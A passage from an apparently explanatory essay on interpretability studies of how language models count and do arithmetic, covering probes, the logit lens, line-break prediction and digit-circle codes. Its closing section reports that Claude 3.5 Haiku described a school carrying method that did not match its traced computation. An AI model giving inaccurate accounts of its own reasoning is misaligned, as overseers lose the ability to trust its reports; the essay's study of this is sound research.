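But these experiments mostly tested rows that the models could already count. They are good evidence that some models use an internal tally when they answer correctly, but much weaker evidence about what happens when they answer wrongly. Using a tally is also not enough to show that a model has a concept. A turnstile has no concepts, but if someone changes its display from 20 to 30, it will show 31 after the next person, just as gpt-oss-20b continued from a transplanted count.

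Budding's standard of tacit knowledge suggests a stricter test. Researchers could steer a model's tally from four plums to five, then ask the model whether there are enough for five plates, whether there are more than four, and how many will be left if someone eats one. If all three answers changed to fit the new tally, it would play much more of the role we expect of a concept of number than if it only determined the total the model gives.

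## Where the count is lost between representation and answer

When a probe recovers the right count but the model answers wrongly, the fault may lie between the activations that carry the count and the output digit. Several recent studies claim to have located this fault, but in different parts of the network.

### From a magnitude to a digit

An internal count can be a magnitude such as 3.2, but an answer has to be a token. The output head makes the conversion by giving every token a score. Suppose the last activation vector contains just two numbers, the internal count c and a constant 1, and the output head's weights for digit k are k and −k²/2. The score of digit k is then

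z_k = k·c − k²/2

which equals c²/2 − (k − c)²/2. The first term is the same for every digit, so the digit closest to c gets the highest score. For c = 3.2, "2" scores 4.4, "3" scores 5.1 and "4" scores 4.8. A model that always picks the highest score answers "3".

A small disturbance can change the model's answer. If a late layer adds 0.4 to c, "3" scores 6.3 and "4" scores 6.4, so the model answers "4". A probe applied before that layer would still recover the original value of 3.2.

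The answer can also go wrong while c stays the same. If the vector had more entries, a late layer might write something there that adds 12 to the score of "8", raising it from −6.4 to 5.6 and putting it ahead of "3". Or the output head might use only a tenth of c, so that digit k scores 0.1·k·c − k²/2. The model would then answer "1" for every count from one to nine. In both cases, a probe could recover 3.2 even from the last vector.

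### Applying the output head early

To find the layer where an answer goes wrong, researchers often use the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. They take the residual stream at an intermediate layer, apply the model's final normalization and output head, and see which token scores highest. The logit lens needs no training because it uses the model's own weights, unlike a probe, which learns its weights from labelled examples.

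The logit lens can miss a count that is present. Suppose an intermediate layer holds the two numbers in reverse order, as (1, c), and a later layer swaps them. Digit k then scores k − c·k²/2 at the intermediate layer. For c = 3.2 the logit lens gives "1", although the model later answers "3". A wrong digit in the logit lens therefore means that the output head could not read the count at that layer, but the count may still be present.

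### Counts along directions that the output head barely reads

Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, gave Qwen3-8B passages that mentioned cats among other animals and asked how many cats there were. Garcia varied the length of the passage and the number of other animals separately from the number of cats, so length alone could not give the answer. Linear probes recovered the count with an R² above 0.99 in most layers, and rounding a probe's prediction gave the right digit 98.7% of the time. The model itself scored the right digit highest among the digits 1 to 9 only 13.7% of the time, barely better than guessing (11.1%).

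Garcia's explanation is that the probe's direction is almost perpendicular to the output head's weights for the digits. The measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors w and u:

cos = (w · u) / (‖w‖ ‖u‖)

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The absolute cosines averaged 0.016 and did not exceed 0.032 at any layer. Garcia found the same pattern in Pythia, Mistral and a larger Qwen model.

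Training could produce this. Each time a digit appears in the training text, training moves the output head's weights for that digit towards the activations that preceded it. Most digits in ordinary text belong to dates, numbered lists and the like, so the weights would rarely move towards a direction that encodes how many things a passage has mentioned. Garcia found some support for this account. Further training on counting questions brought the directions closer together, but further training on sums such as "3+4=7" did not.

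Sunnam, Magazine and colleagues, in *The Unembedding Bottleneck*, reached a similar diagnosis for single-digit counting. They found that the count remained decodable through the final layer, but in a direction perpendicular to the output head's weights for digits. A probe-guided correction to the output head restored accuracy by up to 80% across six models while changing only about 0.001% of their weights.

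### What a small cosine shows

Two unrelated directions in Qwen3-8B's 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. Garcia's figures are therefore close to chance, which is good evidence that the count has no special alignment with the digits. This lack of alignment explains the errors only if the alignment is better when the model answers correctly. Garcia's other measurements allow a rough comparison.

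| What the probe predicts | Model's accuracy | Typical cosine with the output head |
|---|---|---|
| Count, in artificial passages | 14% | 0.016 |
| Count, in more natural passages | 89% | 0.015 |
| Count, after training the digits' weights on counting | 52% | 0.028 |
| The model's own next token | not applicable | 0.10 to 0.12 |
| Answer letter in a multiple-choice exam | 70% | 0.31 to 0.48 |

The second row is the strongest evidence against the explanation. On varied passages about dogs, flowers, tools and other things, the same model was right 88.7% of the time with cosines just as small. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the model could write up to 15 tokens here, while the 13.7% comes from its scores at a single position. The third row doesn't have this mismatch. After training, the model chose the right digit about half the time, although the cosine was still below the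 0.032 that Garcia treats as a sign that the output head cannot read the count.

The higher cosines in the last two rows show that a probe can align with the output head's weights even in so many dimensions. But a higher cosine is expected when a probe is trained to predict the next token, because the output head's weights determine that token and the probe will tend to recover them.

A model can answer correctly even when the cosine is small, because the score also depends on how far the activations move. In the two-number example, an output head that picks up only a tenth of the count gives the right digit if the vector contains 10c instead of c. The cosine also depends on which direction is used. As with the steering experiments on truthfulness, the best direction for a probe may differ from the direction in which the activations change. When Garcia used the difference between average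 activations, the cosine was 0.038, about three times chance.

Comparing the count with one digit at a time may also miss the relevant alignment, because choosing between "3" and "4" depends on the difference between their weights. Garcia also tested the model on finding the largest number in a passage. On that task, the probe's cosines with single digits were near chance (0.019), but its cosine with the direction that best orders the digits was clearly higher (0.088).

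A simpler problem with the 13.7% is that, at the position Garcia tested, the model gave the nine digits a combined probability of at most 1.5%. It was about to write something else, such as a space or a line break, so the digits' scores there may be a poor guide to the answer it would eventually give. When Garcia let the unmodified model write freely, its accuracy ranged from 0.1% to 38.8%, depending on the prompt and the number of tokens allowed. Some of the gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's therefore comes from how Garcia elicited the answer.

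### Whether a repair reveals a count or teaches one

Garcia tested the diagnosis by retraining only the output head's 36,864 weights for the nine digits. Accuracy at choosing among the digits rose from 13.7% to 60.7% for the cats, from 49.3% to 98.0% for letters in words, and from 57.7% to 99.2% for lists. Assigning the new weights to the wrong digits removed the gain.

When the repaired model could write freely, its accuracy was 0%. Garcia says this is because the model begins to reason in words, and the repair affects only digits. But in one version of this test, the unmodified model gave a digit within eight tokens on nearly every prompt and was right 25.5% of the time, while the repaired model gave no digit on any of 2,000 prompts. Only the digits' weights had changed, so the repair must have lowered the digits' scores relative to other tokens. This could happen because the training compared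 the digits only with each other.

A simpler change separates the choice of digit from the competition with other tokens. Garcia multiplied the digits' weights by three without changing their directions. The right digit then came first among all 152,000 tokens 26.5% of the time, up from 0%, and close to the 26.8% of the time it came first among the digits alone in the same test. Multiplying every digit's weights by the same number can't add information about which count goes with which digit, so the model must already have contained this much of the connection between counts and digits.

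The retrained weights are harder to interpret. They form a linear classifier trained on labelled counts, much like a probe, so their success adds little to the evidence that the last vector carries the count. Retraining cannot have supplied the totals, since nine fixed sets of weights cannot find the cats in a passage. But it may have supplied the disputed connection between each internal count and its digit.

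How far a repair generalises is some evidence of what the model learned from it. Weights trained on passages about five kinds of object gave the right digit 65.2% of the time for three other kinds. But weights trained on natural passages did not help with artificial ones (18.0%, against 20.7% before), and weights trained on artificial passages cut the model's accuracy in its usual chat format from 91% to about 45%. The repair works across objects but not across kinds of prompt, which is more like adding a connection for one kind of text than removing a single obstacle.

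Garcia's other repair retrained attention with LoRA, a method that keeps a weight matrix W fixed and trains two much smaller matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W. This retraining involved 7.67 million weights, and afterwards the model averaged 83.1% accuracy over five runs (71.5% to 89.0%) when answering freely. The logit lens at the last layer now ranked the correct digit first, compared with a median rank of about 56,000 before. A probe's direction at the second layer was no closer to the digits than before, so Garcia concludes that the model still encodes the count in the same way but now moves it to where the output head can read it.

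According to a web page about *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, Garcia then tried to show that attention was the right part to retrain, but in a matched run, retraining only the MLP blocks gave 96.0% accuracy, compared with 63.5% for attention. Yet the logit lens ranked the correct digit about 3,400th after the MLP training and 9th after the attention training. Garcia takes this as support for the geometric account, with the MLP blocks improving the answer in some other way. But a model that writes the right digit must rank it first when it writes it, so the logit-lens rank that Garcia measured is a poor guide to whether the model can give the count.

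Millions of adjustable weights are enough to teach a model something new, so the 83.1% does not show that the ability was already there. A better test would be to retrain a model on passages with one to six cats and then ask it about seven, eight and nine. If the model already connects its internal counts with digits and training only strengthens that connection, it should do well on the new numbers. If training builds the connections one number at a time, the model should fail on them.

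### An answer written near the end

Venkatesh attributes the errors to MLP blocks at 85% to 93% of a network's depth. In Llama-3.2-1B, which answers "8" when asked to count ten apples, the logit lens gives "12" just before the MLP block in layer 14 of 16 and "8" just after it. In Llama-3.2-3B, the logit lens gives "14" at layer 22, the correct "10" at layer 24, and "14" again at layer 26 of 28.

To test whether these blocks cause the errors, Venkatesh replaced a block's output with zeros. For the larger model, Venkatesh also replaced the output with the block's average on lists of different words. The table shows the models' answers.

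| Number of apples | 1B model, unchanged | 1B model, layer 14 zeroed | 3B model, layer 26 zeroed | 3B model, layer 26 averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 14 | 11 |
| 11 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| 15 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 14 |

With the average output, the 3B model's answers follow the length of the list and are never off by more than one. Every list received the same replacement, so the replacement cannot have supplied the different totals. This is good evidence that the model had a nearly correct count and that the block in layer 26 interfered with it.

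The 1B model gives no such evidence. Removing the block corrected no errors and made the one correct answer wrong. Venkatesh says the block overwrites a correct count, but the number it replaced was "12" for every list of eight to fifteen apples, so no correct count was readable through the output head. The evidence for a correct count comes from a probe that Venkatesh trained on only 13 prompts, and that probe may have recovered the length of the text instead.

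### Suppression and crowding

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* makes a similar claim about letters. In Qwen2.5-3B, probes for the letter count were more than 80% accurate at the end of the word but less accurate at the end of the prompt. This suggests that some of the information is lost between those two positions, before any late layer could suppress it.

To measure suppression, the study applied the logit lens and calculated

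Δp = P(the answer the model gives) − P(the correct answer)

at each layer. In questions that Qwen2.5-3B got wrong, the gap grew mostly in the last two layers. The last layer's attention added about 9 percentage points and its MLP block about 8, while the MLP block before them added 4. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last MLP block added about 7.5 points and attention almost nothing.

However, the gap can grow without the correct answer being suppressed. Suppose the logit lens gives "1" a probability of 2% and the correct "2" a probability of 1% at some layer, and that these rise to 60% and 30% by the final layer. The gap has grown from 1 percentage point to 30, even though the correct answer has become thirty times more probable. The study measured only questions that the model got wrong, so the wrong answer always ended up more probable than the correct one. If the same components also raise the probability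 of "1" when "1" is correct, they may be producing a default answer regardless of what the word contains.

Patching gives some independent evidence that one attention head in Qwen's last layer works against correct answers. Copying the head's output from a prompt with the desired answer into another prompt made that answer less likely, by about 10% to 15% of the difference between the two prompts. The effect is small, and the study left possible fixes to later work.

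*Count Me If You Can*, by Bai and Mehrotra, describes a fault that would affect only larger numbers. In two models of about 30 billion parameters, the average activations for neighbouring large counts were three to six times closer together than those for neighbouring small counts. In the two-number example, suppose counts of 7, 8 and 9 produce internal values of 7, 7.2 and 7.4. The output head would give "7" for all three. A probe trained on these values could recover each count exactly by multiplying the differences by five, which would explain why a linear probe can still recover the count when the model's answer is wrong.

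Bai and Mehrotra also found that suppressing late MLP blocks improved accuracy on large counts by up to 20% without reducing accuracy on small ones. This is some of the better evidence for late interference, because suppressing a component adds no information about the right answer. But the finding may not apply widely. Ait Hou and colleagues tried a comparable late-layer fix, and it helped Qwen much more than Gemma, although the two models made similar mistakes.

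### The same question about pictures

*The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, from July 2026, studied four models that answer questions about images of one to nine objects. The researchers trained one probe to predict the true count and another to predict the model's answer, then scored how closely the two probes' directions matched, from 0 for perpendicular to 1 for identical. The scores were close to 0 both for circular probes and for probes with a hidden layer, so the researchers concluded that the count and the answer lie along different directions.

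This comparison needs a baseline, because even unrelated directions in a large space are nearly perpendicular. The models' accuracy on these images ranged from 24% to 92%. When a model is right 92% of the time, the two probes are trained on almost the same labels. If their directions still differ greatly, the most likely reason is that many different directions can predict the same labels. Comparing two probes trained separately on the true count would show how much of the difference arises this way.

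The researchers also steered InternVL2-1B by shifting its activations along w_y − w_ŷ, the difference between the probe's weights for the true count y and the model's answer ŷ. Accuracy on one set of images rose from about 27% to 46%, while random shifts of the same size did not help. But calculating this direction requires knowing the true count, so the shift might insert the right answer into a model that did not have it. Steering towards a number chosen at random would be a better control. If the model gave that number as often as it gave the true count when steered towards it, the experiment would only show that the direction can change the answer.

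In the study's practical correction, the researchers use a probe to predict which answers are wrong, then tell the model that those answers are wrong and ask again, without giving it the right number. This raised InternVL2-4B's accuracy on one set of images from 34.6% to 50.2%, the largest gain in the study. Asking again about every image raised it to 50.9%, and asking again about randomly chosen images, as many as the probe had flagged, raised it to 45.7%, so most of the gain in this case came from the second attempt. The model could evidently name the right number for many images it had first got wrong, although being told that its first answer was wrong also left it with fewer numbers to choose from.

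### A count without a word for it

Two explanations are possible when a model's activations carry the right count but its answer is wrong. The model may have the count but fail to output it because something interferes along the way. Or its activations may carry a signal that rises with the number of items, but that training never connected to number words.

In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) built a small model in which the second explanation is true by design. They trained it to count characters in text up to 99, but black stones on a Go board only up to 49. The model had therefore used the word "75" for text but had never seen it paired with a picture. It counted perfectly within both training ranges, but its accuracy on boards with 50 to 99 stones was 0%. Its wrong answers clustered on 49 and on small numbers such as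 5 and 6.

The researchers report that a probe recovered the true number of stones even on boards with 120. But the probe only detected whether each position held a stone, and the researchers added up the detections themselves. The result shows that the model registered every stone, but not that it represented their total.

In another test, the model saw a board and a row of characters and had to say whether there were as many stones as characters. It had been trained on this comparison only with boards of up to 49 stones, but it was right more than 70% of the time on boards with 50 to 99, where guessing would give 50%. So it had some information about how many stones there were and could compare that with the number of characters, even though it couldn't name the number. Above 99 stones, its accuracy fell to chance.

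Counting in the two media also relied on largely separate attention heads, which Pang and colleagues take as evidence that the model has no common number system. The successful comparisons suggest that the separation is incomplete. Pang and colleagues report a similar gap between counting text and counting pictures in Qwen3-VL-32B, whose accuracy on boards fell sharply above five stones. But nobody controlled which numbers that model had seen paired with pictures, so its failure could come from a missing connection or from interference with an existing one.

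For text, changing the prompt helps distinguish the two explanations. Venkatesh found that Llama-3.2-3B answers "14" for ten apples separated by spaces, but "10" when they are separated by commas, line breaks or vertical bars. It also answers "10" under two rewordings of the original question. So the model can connect a list of ten apples with the word "ten". Together with the ablation, this makes interference the better explanation of its error.

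Qwen3-8B may have learned to connect its internal count with digits for some texts and not for others. Garcia found that the probe directions for counts in natural and artificial passages were nearly perpendicular (a cosine of 0.114). If these are separate internal counts, training could have connected the first with digits but not the second, which would fit both the model's success on natural passages and the failure of repairs to carry over. Researchers could test this by steering the count in a natural passage from three to five, checking whether the answer changes to "5", and then doing the same in an artificial passage. Dai and Fan changed gpt-oss-20b's total in this way by transplanting states, but they used rows that the model could already count.

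Llama-3.2-1B fits neither explanation well. It can give "10" as a total, and does so correctly when the repeated item is the digit 1 or 0. But for ten apples it answers "8" whichever separator is used, and removing the block that writes "8" does not produce the right number. The model may have no usable count of repeated words. If so, the probe recovered the length of the list, and the model did not lose a correct count before answering.

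## Numbers that models use without stating them

In most of the counting experiments, the model had to state a total, so it could have a good count and still give the wrong number. But models also need quantities they aren't asked to state, because some next tokens depend on them. For example, emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of a fixed width, and to predict where a line will end, a model has to track the line's current length.

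### Room for one more word

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. They wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku gave line breaks a high probability in the right places at every width.

In one example, no line is longer than 50 characters. The current line has 42, and the next word, "aluminum", would add ten with its space and full stop. The line should therefore end here, and Haiku gives a line break a probability of 79%. Neither 42 nor 50 appears in the text, and Haiku can't find the number of characters just by counting tokens, because tokens vary in length.

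The calculation starts in the first layer, where several attention heads (the separate units that make up a layer's attention) estimate the length of the line. Together they roughly multiply the number of tokens since the last line break by the average token length, about four characters, and then correct for longer or shorter tokens. Heads in the second layer refine the estimate. At each line break, Haiku's activations also encode the width of the line that has just ended.

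Other heads then compare the current length with that width to estimate how many characters remain. Near the end of the network, Haiku combines this estimate with the length of the word it would write next. The two quantities vary along nearly perpendicular directions, so a single flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, such a boundary ranked a place with a line break above a place without one 91% of the time.

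### Why the count lies on a curve

Gurnee and colleagues averaged Haiku's activations for each character count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages traced a twisting curve, with six dimensions needed to capture 95% of their variation. A linear probe still recovers the count from the model's early activations with an R² of 0.985, even though the averages don't lie along a straight line.

A curve makes it easier to compare the character count with the line width. Attention compares two vectors by multiplying their matching entries and adding up the products. If Haiku stored a count of 42 and a width of 50 as plain numbers, the result would be 42 × 50 = 2,100. At 45 characters it would be 2,250, and it would keep rising steadily without marking the point where the line is nearly full.

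Now place each number n on a circle at an angle of 2n degrees, so that 42 is at 84° and 50 is at 100°. If an attention head turns the current count by 16° before comparing it with the width, the result is

cos(2 × width − 2 × count − 16°)

which reaches its maximum of 1 at 42 characters. At 20 characters it is cos 44°, or about 0.72. The same head also responds most strongly to 72 characters on a line of 80, so it detects that eight characters remain whatever the width. Haiku's curve is more complicated than a circle, but its heads work in this way. It uses several with different offsets, because one of them alone would respond similarly to 5 and 17 remaining characters.

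The researchers tested whether Haiku uses the curve by removing the six dimensions that contain it. This did much more harm than removing random dimensions, but only where the next token was a line break. They also replaced the average activations for 42 characters with those for other counts, which changed whether Haiku predicted a line break. Replacing the activations in only those six dimensions was enough to do this.

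Gurnee and colleagues also used what they had learned to cause an error. Some of the heads that attend to the last line break also attend to "@@", which marks positions in lists of changes to program code. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" text, without changing the length of the line, drew these heads away and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried left a line break as the most likely token. The "@@" also caused errors when they asked Haiku directly which of two lines was shorter, which suggests that it can use a similar measurement to answer a question. These errors come from a misleading cue, so they don't show that Haiku lacks a measure of length.

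The measure is approximate. Probes trained to identify the exact count were typically off by about five characters, and the features that respond to longer lines cover wider ranges. In this respect it is more like the estimates of the Pirahã adults, whose errors grew with the number of objects, than like exact counting.

The researchers had first tried to understand the behaviour with probes and patching alone, but made little progress. They looked for quantities that Haiku does not represent separately, such as a mixture of position and line width, and they did not expect it to store the width only at line breaks. If they had stopped there, their failure might have looked like evidence that Haiku keeps no count.

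### Line breaks in open models

*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (T-Tech, 2026) repeats part of this work on models whose weights are public. The researchers wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters, checked whether each model predicted the line breaks, and trained linear probes to recover the number of characters since the last break.

| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best probe's R² | Layer of best probe |
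|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.87 | 11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.85 | 5 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.72 | 6 |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.74 | 3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64% to 75% (range for the Gemma-3 family) | 0.49 | 18 |
| GPT-2 | 12% to 20% (range for the GPT-2 family) | 0.36 | 6 |

Most of these models track their position in a line, but GPT-2 does so poorly. Size does not explain this, since the largest GPT-2 predicted 19.7% of the line breaks and the much smaller Pythia-410m predicted 63.8%. T-Tech suggests that the models differ because their training data contained different amounts of formatted text.

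How well a probe reads the position is a poor guide to how well a model predicts breaks. Probes read the position about equally well in the two Pythia models, but the larger model predicts far more of the breaks. The probe does badly in Gemma-3-4B even though the Gemma-3 models predict breaks well, perhaps because the position is encoded along a curve that a linear probe captures poorly. The layers where probes worked best came later than in Haiku and were never among the first two.

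This replication is weaker evidence than the original because the researchers made no interventions. They also used only one line width, so their results don't show whether these models adjust to different widths as Haiku does.

### Sums that are wrong by one digit

Models also have to represent numbers that appear in the text as numerals. The correct answer to 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 is 833. A person estimating the total might say 831 or 834, but *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2025) found that models are more likely to make errors such as 633 or 823, which are further from the right answer but differ from it in only one digit.

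When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers in 5,000 test sums, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit, and it was often not the last. If the model had added rough magnitudes and then converted the result into a numeral, its wrong answers should have clustered around the right one.

Levy and Geva also asked Llama which of two numbers was larger when they differed in only one digit. It was right 94% of the time when the units differed, 97% when the tens differed and 92% when the hundreds differed. If Llama were comparing rough magnitudes, it would be much less accurate on 121 and 122 than on 121 and 821.

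To find out how the model represents numbers, they trained probes that place each digit d on a circle at

(cos(2πd/10), sin(2πd/10))

so that 9 is next to 0. With one circle per digit, the probes recovered every digit of a new number 91% of the time in Llama and 92% in Mistral 7B. Probes for most other bases were right less than 20% of the time. A single circle for the whole number was almost never right. Tokenization does not force this code on Llama, which reads each number up to 999 as one token.

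Finally, they moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which adds 5 modulo 10 and so should turn 375 into 325. On prompts like "375 + 0 =", the model then gave exactly the intended number 10% to 15% of the time, and a number close to it about half the time. A comparable edit along a straight line worked less than 1% of the time. The digit circles therefore affect the answer, but the low rate of exact matches suggests that the model also represents the number in another form, or had already copied it elsewhere.

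Levy and Geva suggest that storing a number digit by digit protects against noise. If a model stores 120 as a single value, a 1% error turns it into about 121, but the same error is too small to turn a stored digit 2 into a 3. When a digit does change, though, the answer can be wrong by hundreds.

### Addition as rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the activations for a number a follow a combination of

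a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The first term is a straight line. Each value of T adds a circle that the number goes around once every T steps. The combined shape is called a helix.

On a circle, adding numbers means adding angles. For example, to add 27 and 35 on the circle that repeats every 100, each unit is 3.6°, so 27 is at 97.2° and 35 is at 126°. Their sum is 223.2°, the position of 62. On the circle that repeats every 10, each unit is 36°, so the angles are 252° and 180°. They add up to 432°, or one full turn and 72°, the position of 2. Noise of 4° would move the first result to 61 or 63, but it is much too small to change the last digit on the second circle, so the two circles together still give 62.

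To test this account, the researchers changed the first number in a sum, then replaced the new number's activations with the values the helix formula gives for the original number. In GPT-J, this raised the score of the original sum's answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they used the original number's real activations and 3.09 when they used a polynomial with the same number of terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect.

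They also traced the calculation through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention brings the two numbers to the last position, mostly in layers 9 to 14. MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later blocks turn it into an answer. How the blocks combine the two helices is less clear. They could use the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate this step. The helix also explained less about multiplication, division and simple equations, so the models probably represent numbers in other ways too.

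This code may explain the errors Levy and Geva reported. 633 and 833 occupy the same place on all four circles because their difference, 200, is a multiple of all four periods (2, 5, 10 and 100). 823 and 833 occupy the same place on three of the circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark did not study sums this large, but if the same circles help produce such sums, errors of exactly 10 or 100 would be easy to make.

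### Whether such a code can represent magnitude

A grasp of magnitude requires at least representing 8 as more than 7 and closer to 7 than to 70. A circle that repeats every ten cannot represent this, because it places 9 as close to 0 as to 8 and puts 3 and 93 at the same point. A model that had only circles with short periods could get last digits right without representing which of two numbers was larger.

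Besides circles that repeat over short intervals, the helix in these models has a straight line that keeps numbers in order and a circle that repeats every 100, which keeps them in order over most of its range. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) had already found a similar split, in which slowly repeating features approximate the size of the answer and quickly repeating ones help determine details such as whether it is even.

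A model that encodes numbers as digits may still have a concept of magnitude. People write numbers in digits too, and compare 633 with 833 by looking at the first digit. Having the concept depends on being able to use the code to order numbers and draw conclusions from the order. Llama orders pairs of numbers well, so it passes part of this test of use and inference. But the distance between the numbers hardly affects its accuracy, which suggests that it compares digits and has little sense of how far apart the numbers are.

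A model would have a more serious gap if it failed to connect numerals with quantities. Haiku represents the length of a 42-character line, and it can also add 42 to another number, but these could be unrelated abilities. Researchers could test this by copying its representation of 42 characters into an addition problem in place of one of the numbers. If the answer changed to match, Haiku would be using the same representation for the length and the numeral, or would at least be able to convert one into the other.

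### The right digit behind a wrong sum

*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) looks for correct sums inside a model that gave wrong ones. The model, Gemma 2 2B, added pairs of three-digit numbers with totals below 1,000 and got 3,329 of nearly 320,000 sums wrong, or about 1%. The hundreds digit was wrong in all but one of these errors, and the tens digit in about two thirds, so most of the errors affected more than one digit. This differs from the pattern in Llama. Some of the wrong answers may have been close to correct, since answering 392 instead of 402 changes two digits but is off by only ten.

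Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, so the researchers trained probes to predict only the hundreds digit, using activations at the equals sign. They chose 800 sums, half of which Gemma had got wrong. A linear probe that treated the digit as a quantity did badly at every layer. Circular probes, probes with a hidden layer, and classifiers with a separate score for each digit all recovered the correct digit more than 90% of the time in the last layers. They recovered the digit Gemma was about to write with similar accuracy.

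A probe that could read only Gemma's own answer would have found the correct digit on about half of these sums. The actual probe was more than 90% accurate, so it must have found the correct digit on at least about 80% of the sums Gemma got wrong. But the correct digit may have had the second-highest output score on those sums, in which case it could also be read from the output scores.

The probe might also have read the two numbers from the activations and learned to add them itself. To check this, Sun and colleagues trained probes with a hidden layer to read the two numbers at layer 5, and these recovered each digit 88% to 100% of the time. But probes for the sum did badly at layer 5 and became accurate only at much later layers. If a probe could compute the sum just by reading the two numbers, it should have succeeded at layer 5.

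This is good evidence that the later layers contribute something, but not that they contain a finished answer. A probe could find the hundreds digit by combining the sum of the two hundreds digits with information about whether to carry a one. With only 560 training examples, the probe might learn to do this when the model has already computed both pieces, but not when the probe has to start from the original numbers. Sun and colleagues similarly conclude that the probes probably refine partial and noisy information about the result.

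The researchers then trained detectors to predict whether Gemma had made a mistake. Some compared the predictions of two probes, one for the correct digit and one for Gemma's answer. Most detectors were right more than 90% of the time. Detectors trained on these bare sums were still about 85% accurate on additions inside word problems. For additions in freely written reasoning, the best detector was right 72% of the time. A detector may partly learn which sums are hard, as Ashuach and colleagues found for other questions, so its success is weaker evidence of a hidden answer than the success of the probe for the correct digit.

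The detectors were modestly useful for correcting errors. In the word problems, one detector flagged 178 steps that were wrong and 22 that were right, and the researchers asked Gemma to redo them. The best prompts left all 22 correct steps correct but fixed only 21 of the 178 errors, even though a probe can usually recover the right digit.

### Months that pass through a sum

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that recovered correct sums from Llama 3.1 8B without using a probe to read them. For example, when asked which month comes six months after August, Llama treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 into February. It does this even though it represents the months in a circle and could go round the circle from August.

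Researchers copied part of a model's activations from a question about months into an ordinary addition problem. The model then often answered with the sum from the months question. Months questions with sums of 9 and 21 led to different numbers, although the answer to both is September. The model sometimes answered 114 instead of 14, an error of exactly 100.

Llama gets some of these questions wrong, especially when the answer falls in a later year. For example, the correct answer to "twenty months after October" is June, because 10 + 20 = 30 and month 30 is June. When the researchers copied activations from questions Llama had answered wrongly into an addition problem, Llama still gave the correct sum 63% of the time. In those cases, it had added correctly but failed to turn the sum into the right month. This is stronger evidence of a usable sum than Sun and colleagues' probes, because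 the model's own later layers turned the copied activations into a number, although the researchers had to train a procedure to find which part of the activations to copy.

Llama uses much the same mechanism for weekdays, hours and ordinary addition. Silencing 28 neurons in one MLP block reduced its accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while silencing all the others in that block left it at 86%. The shared mechanism is close to the common cause that Budding's account of tacit knowledge requires. Moving the model's representation of the sum along its circles also changed the month in the answer, but only when the researchers made the circles many times larger than normal. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* therefore calls its account of the mechanism "compelling, but incomplete".

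### An explanation that does not match the calculation

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it did a sum with what they could trace inside the model. For 36 + 59, they found two parallel routes. One adds the numbers' approximate sizes and gets a total near 92. The other uses something like a memorised table to find that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95.

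When the researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. They traced the calculation again in this conversation and found the same two routes. Haiku's explanation is partly right, since one route does combine the 6 and the 9, but it leaves out the rough estimate and includes a carrying step that the researchers did not find. Their method captures only part of what happens inside the model, so they could have missed such a step.

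The researchers point out that a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to add by a different process during training. Haiku also uses the same table entry when nobody has asked for a sum. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the entry helps Haiku predict the year of publication, because volume 1 appeared in 1960 and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the entry for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

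Haiku can therefore add in situations very unlike a school exercise, but it explains its method poorly. Its explanation is weak evidence about the method, because a model that really did carry the 1 would probably give the same explanation. It is also weak evidence that Haiku lacks a concept of number, since people can add reliably without being able to describe how they do it.
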